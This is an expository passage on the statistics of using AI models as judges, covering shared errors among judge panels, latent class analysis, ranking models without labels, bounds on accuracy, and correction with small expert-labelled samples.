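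People may disagree about what makes a court verdict correct. Suppose a defendant committed a burglary but the prosecution couldn't prove it. A jury that acquits has made a mistake if the correct verdict depends on what the defendant did, but not if it depends on the evidence presented in court. The judge and jury heard the same evidence, so their agreement may mainly reflect how convincing it was. Analyzing their verdicts could then be a poor way to estimate how often courts convict innocent people.

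Pepe and Janes object that when a disease is defined only as a hidden class, the accuracy of a test for it isn't well defined. In 2005 they concluded that the results of latent class analysis could not be endorsed as scientific. In the milder published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about shared errors, using a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work. The melioidosis study meets much of this standard, because melioidosis is an infection with a known bacterium, whether or not a test detects it.

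Unsound arguments are harder to define independently of the people who judge them. If three philosophers from the same school grade a set of arguments, the hidden class may be the arguments that their school rejects, and the analysis will produce high estimates of all three graders' accuracy at recognizing unsound ones. Replacing one with a philosopher from another tradition may not help. If the newcomer is right where the other two share a mistake, a model that assumes the graders' errors are independent will treat the disagreement as the newcomer's error, as it did with grader A. To avoid this, the analyst would need to know in advance which graders are likely to share errors.

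## Panels of AI judges treated as imperfect tests

Knowing which graders share errors is especially important for AI judges, because they are cheap enough to grade thousands of answers and evaluators often combine several, hoping their errors will cancel out. Researchers have used questions with known answers to measure how accurate AI judges are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### One judge, with and without the answer key

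*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested AI judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency is for cells made in a certain way. A program computed the correct answers from the records of 45,441 experimental devices. Six question-answering systems built on a small open model gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 marked each answer correct or incorrect.

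Claude's verdicts matched the computed truth for 99.4% of the answers when it had the answer key and 84.9% when it didn't. The second figure is only slightly better than the 79.6% that a judge would get by rejecting every answer. Without the key, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.98 to 0.56. Showing Claude the passages that the systems had retrieved raised its agreement only to 86.1%, because the median of hundreds of papers can't be worked out from eight passages.

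Most of these errors cancelled out in the overall score. Without the key, Claude wrongly accepted about 400 answers and wrongly rejected about 280, so it passed 23.0% of all answers, close to the true rate of 20.4%. An evaluator who saw only that score would have thought the judge was very accurate.

We can't infer from these figures how well Claude would judge a philosophical argument, because the whole argument is on the page, whereas nobody could confirm a median from a two-sentence answer. But the study does show that a judge's accuracy with an answer key is a poor guide to its accuracy without one.

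Without an answer key, evaluators sometimes try to assess a judge by measuring how closely its verdicts follow a consistent pattern. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. One common statistic, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one point on a list tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for perfect ones, although Claude had credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, so it mainly reflected the answers rather than the judge.

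### How many votes a panel is worth

Asking the same judge again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026), seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged answers to reasoning questions ten times each. A model that was wrong about an answer once was usually wrong about it again. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten verdicts from one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

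Judges from different developers might be expected to do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

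For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy, where *k* is the actual number of judges:

```
effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

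                           = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)

                           = 2.18
```

Adding more judges with the same average correlation would hardly help. A panel of a hundred would be worth 2.5 independent judges, and no panel, however large, would be worth more than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items. In simulations where the nine judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, it was right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

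Some of these shared errors may be mistakes or close calls by the human annotators, since the dataset includes many ambiguous items. But this can't explain all of them, because the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent judges when they compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct answers. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

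Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Error correlations were only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. An analyst therefore can't identify which judges share errors by looking at who made them. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

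Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have been worth four to six independent ones. The comparison favors people, however, because the reference answer is the majority view of the same group, so a mistake most of them made would count as correct. Most of the nine models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

### How shared errors mislead the analysis

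Suppose two related AI models and a panel of experts each judge 1,000 arguments, half of them unsound. All three graders correctly judge 80% of the sound arguments and 80% of the unsound ones, and the experts' errors are independent of the models'. The two models both misjudge 8% of the arguments in each class, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent of each other. Within each class, their errors therefore have a covariance of 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25, which is lower than the average among Kohli's judges.

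The three-test solution from the previous section uses the covariance between each pair of graders' flags. With independent errors, every covariance would be 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The shared errors raise the covariance between the two models to 0.13. The analysis still correctly estimates that half the arguments are unsound, but it gets the graders' accuracy wrong. With J again standing for sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is really 0.6 for all three:

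```
J of each model   = √( 0.13 × 0.09 / (0.25 × 0.09) ) = 0.72,  so accuracy = 86%

J of the experts  = √( 0.09 × 0.09 / (0.25 × 0.13) ) = 0.50,  so accuracy = 75%
```

As with grader A in the previous section, the experts seem worse because they don't share the models' mistakes. If the models' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's average pair, the estimates would be 89% for the models and 73% for the experts.

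The analysis also gives the wrong verdict on many individual arguments. The two models agree with each other against the experts on 200 of the 1,000 arguments. The models are right on about 136 of these and the experts on about 64. But the analysis gives the models a 93% chance of being right on each one, so an evaluator who relied on it would overrule the experts on all 200 and be wrong on about a third of them.

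Researchers have seen this kind of failure with real judges. Zhang and Martinez applied latent class analysis to the repeated verdicts and assumed independence. The analysis underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted never contained the true figure.

Adding a term for the correlation between repeated verdicts made the 95% ranges much more reliable. On the balanced set, they contained the true rate of wrong acceptances 90% of the time, though they were about twelve times wider. This version generally needs at least five verdicts per answer, and it still assumes that the judge is better than guessing. On the harder question set, all seven models failed that condition when they had no reference answer, accepting wrong answers at least as often as correct ones.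 These models were fairly small, but hard questions without reference answers are where an evaluator would most want to do without labels.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered little of the accuracy that Kohli's panels lost to shared errors. On the main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers, raised it to 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between the judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

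Weighting can still be worthwhile when some judges are much better than others. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, presents a method that estimates each judge's reliability from the ratings alone and gives more weight to the reliable ones. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than simple averages did. Another advantage over averaging is that a judge that rates at random gets almost no weight. But the method assumes that judges err independently, so it could overestimate the reliability of two judges that make the same mistakes, like the two models in the example.

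### Ranking models without labels

An evaluator may only need to know which of several models is best. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied when an AI judge's scores reveal the correct ranking even though nobody knows how accurate the judge is.

With pass-or-fail scores, one imperfect judge can be enough to rank models correctly. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time gets a pass rate of 68%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 64%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the order is correct. Any judge that is better than guessing will get the order right if its error rates are the same for every model and there are enough questions to rule out chance. If a judge's error rates differ only for its own answers, two judges and four models are enough.

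With three or more score levels, the ranking of models can depend on the kind of mistakes the judge makes, even if the judge makes them equally often for every model. In the following example, a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3).

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores for model A | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 |
| Judge's scores for model B | 25 | 35 | 40 | 2.15 |
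| True quality of A if the judge scores half of poor answers as fair | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| True quality of B if the judge scores half of poor answers as fair | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.90 |

B is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but A is better if the judge scores half of all poor answers as fair and is otherwise accurate. Both possibilities fit the scores perfectly, so collecting more scores from the same judge would not show which model is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any number of judges.

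A judge's errors don't make every pair of models hard to rank. If one model's answers nearly all score "good" and another's nearly all score "poor", their order would be the same under almost any plausible error rates for the judge. Vossler and colleagues therefore propose a Bayesian sensitivity analysis. The analyst first ranks the models assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, then repeats the analysis while letting the rates differ more and more between models. In a separate set of runs, the analyst varies the assumed quality of the judge. A ranking that barely changes across these runs is more trustworthy.

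When error rates were allowed to differ greatly between models, the new rankings still correlated above 0.95 with the original ones on three of the five benchmarks tested. The correlation was 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Changing the assumptions about the judge's quality had little effect on the results.

Vossler and colleagues got more realistic margins of error by averaging over these uncertainties. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, their 95% ranges contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for the usual method, which allows only for chance in the choice of questions. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74% and 37%, so even the better method understated the uncertainty there.

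### Error rates that don't carry over

Pass-or-fail scores give a reliable ranking only if the judge's error rates are the same for every system, and in the solar cell study they weren't. One of the six systems could query the database of devices, and its wrong answers were much more convincing than the others'. Without the answer key, Claude accepted 47% of them, compared with 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers. Claude still put 13 of the 15 pairs of systems in the right order. Qwen3-14B, a smaller judge, got only 8 pairs right, and the system it ranked first looked nothing up and was correct 4.2% of the time.

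Correcting for a judge's average error rates can then increase the error. Across all six systems, Claude had a sensitivity of 69.3% and a specificity of 88.9%. It marked 66.4% of the answers from the system with database access as correct. With these figures, the usual correction formula gives an accuracy of (0.664 + 0.889 − 1) / (0.693 + 0.889 − 1), or 95%. The system's true accuracy was 52.6%, so the correction tripled the error, from about 14 percentage points to 42.

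In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) warn of the same problem when judges grade AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They cite an analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not have caused the drop, since the long attempts could also have involved harder tasks.

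Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks, one in a few steps and the other in many. The judge passes 85% of the first agent's successes, 45% of the second's and 10% of either agent's failures. If an evaluator measured the judge's error rates on short attempts and used them to correct both scores, the first agent would get the right score of 60%, but the second would get 28%. Hiding the agents' identities from the judge wouldn't prevent this error, because the judge responds to the length of the attempt.

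In a partly simulated test with four agents, a correction that used a single set of error rates was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Measuring error rates separately for different kinds of attempt helped but required thousands of labels. Ameur and colleagues have not yet run the main test with live judges, so the distortions could be smaller in real evaluations.

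Style could affect judges of philosophical arguments the way length does here. A judge that experts had checked on arguments from human philosophers might be less accurate on a new AI model's smoother arguments.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An evaluator who doesn't know how the judges' errors are related can report the range of answers that fit the data. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without outside information, the true share of positive cases could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the panel's verdicts, because those verdicts could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that the judges are no worse than guessing doesn't narrow this range, because they could still be guessing.

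The range becomes useful once the evaluator has minimum figures for a judge's accuracy. If the judge marks a share *m* of cases positive, its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*, then:

```
(m + b − 1) / b   ≤   true share of positives   ≤   m / a
```

The upper limit holds because the judge must have identified at least a share *a* of the positives. The lower limit holds because it can have wrongly marked at most a share 1 − *b* of the negatives as positive.

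Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 AI responses that experts had labeled toxic or harmless. GPT-4 marked 56.2% of them toxic. From the labels, the researchers calculated that its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%. The true share of toxic responses was therefore between 46.8% and 74.4%, and the experts had labeled 65.0% toxic. Adding two more judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, didn't narrow the range, because their minimum sensitivity and specificity were lower. If the researchers had recorded only the number of votes for each response, without which model cast each vote, the range would have widened to between 31% and 79%.

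The same approach shows that the three-grader example doesn't establish which graders are better. If the analyst knows only that the covariance between the two models' errors is between 0 and 0.08, the models' accuracy could be anything from 72% to 86%, and the experts' from 75% to 90%. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting such ranges, and stress that the limit on shared errors has to come from a source other than the verdicts.

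Bounds are valid no matter how the judges' errors are related, but they depend on the minimum accuracy assumed for each judge. If the evaluator measured that minimum on one model's answers and the judge is less accurate on another model's, the true value can fall outside the bounds.

### A small sample with expert labels

Experts can avoid the problem of changing error rates by labeling a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Suppose an AI judge passes 700 of a model's 1,000 answers, and experts grade a random 100 of the 1,000. Of those 100, the judge passes 71 and the experts pass 60, so the judge's pass rate is too high by about 11 percentage points. Subtracting 11 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 59%. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 17 of the 100, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with about 10 using the experts' labels alone.

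This works even with a poor judge, because the experts' labels correct its average error on this model. In the test with four agents, random audits of this kind kept the bias below 0.3 points. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. With the best weighting and plenty of AI verdicts, the share of expert labels saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For Claude without the solar cell key, that correlation would be about 0.56 if the experts were always right, so Claude could save roughly 31% of the labels.

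When a judge is no better than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, according to a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that Kohli reports. For example, suppose a model and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and independent errors, and the judge passes the model's answers that match its own. They disagree on 18% of the questions, and the judge is wrong in half of those cases, so its verdicts could save at most 39% of the labels. If both were more accurate, the maximum saving would approach 50% but never reach it.

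This limit matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better judge. In practice the savings are often smaller, or negative. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers. They used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct its verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, this took fewer labels than having people grade a random sample directly for only 6 of 56 pairs. No pair saved labels on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, needed 31% fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answered correctly about 81% of the time, so a judge that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

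Choi and colleagues' method uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Subtracting the judge's average error, as in the example of 1,000 answers, uses the labels for both, so it should rarely do much worse than direct grading if the evaluator weights the verdicts well.

Correct labels for a small sample of answers can improve the estimate of how many answers are correct without showing which verdicts are wrong. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 to 3 percentage points among judges that were better than guessing. The sample had nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the full set, so the improvement looked larger than it would have with a random sample. But the method became no better at identifying which of the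 remaining answers were correct. An evaluator could use such a sample to learn that about 60% of a model's arguments are sound and still not know which ones to act on.

The experts' labels are also an imperfect reference for arguments that nobody can verify, so a random sample of those labels estimates only how many of a model's arguments the experts would accept.
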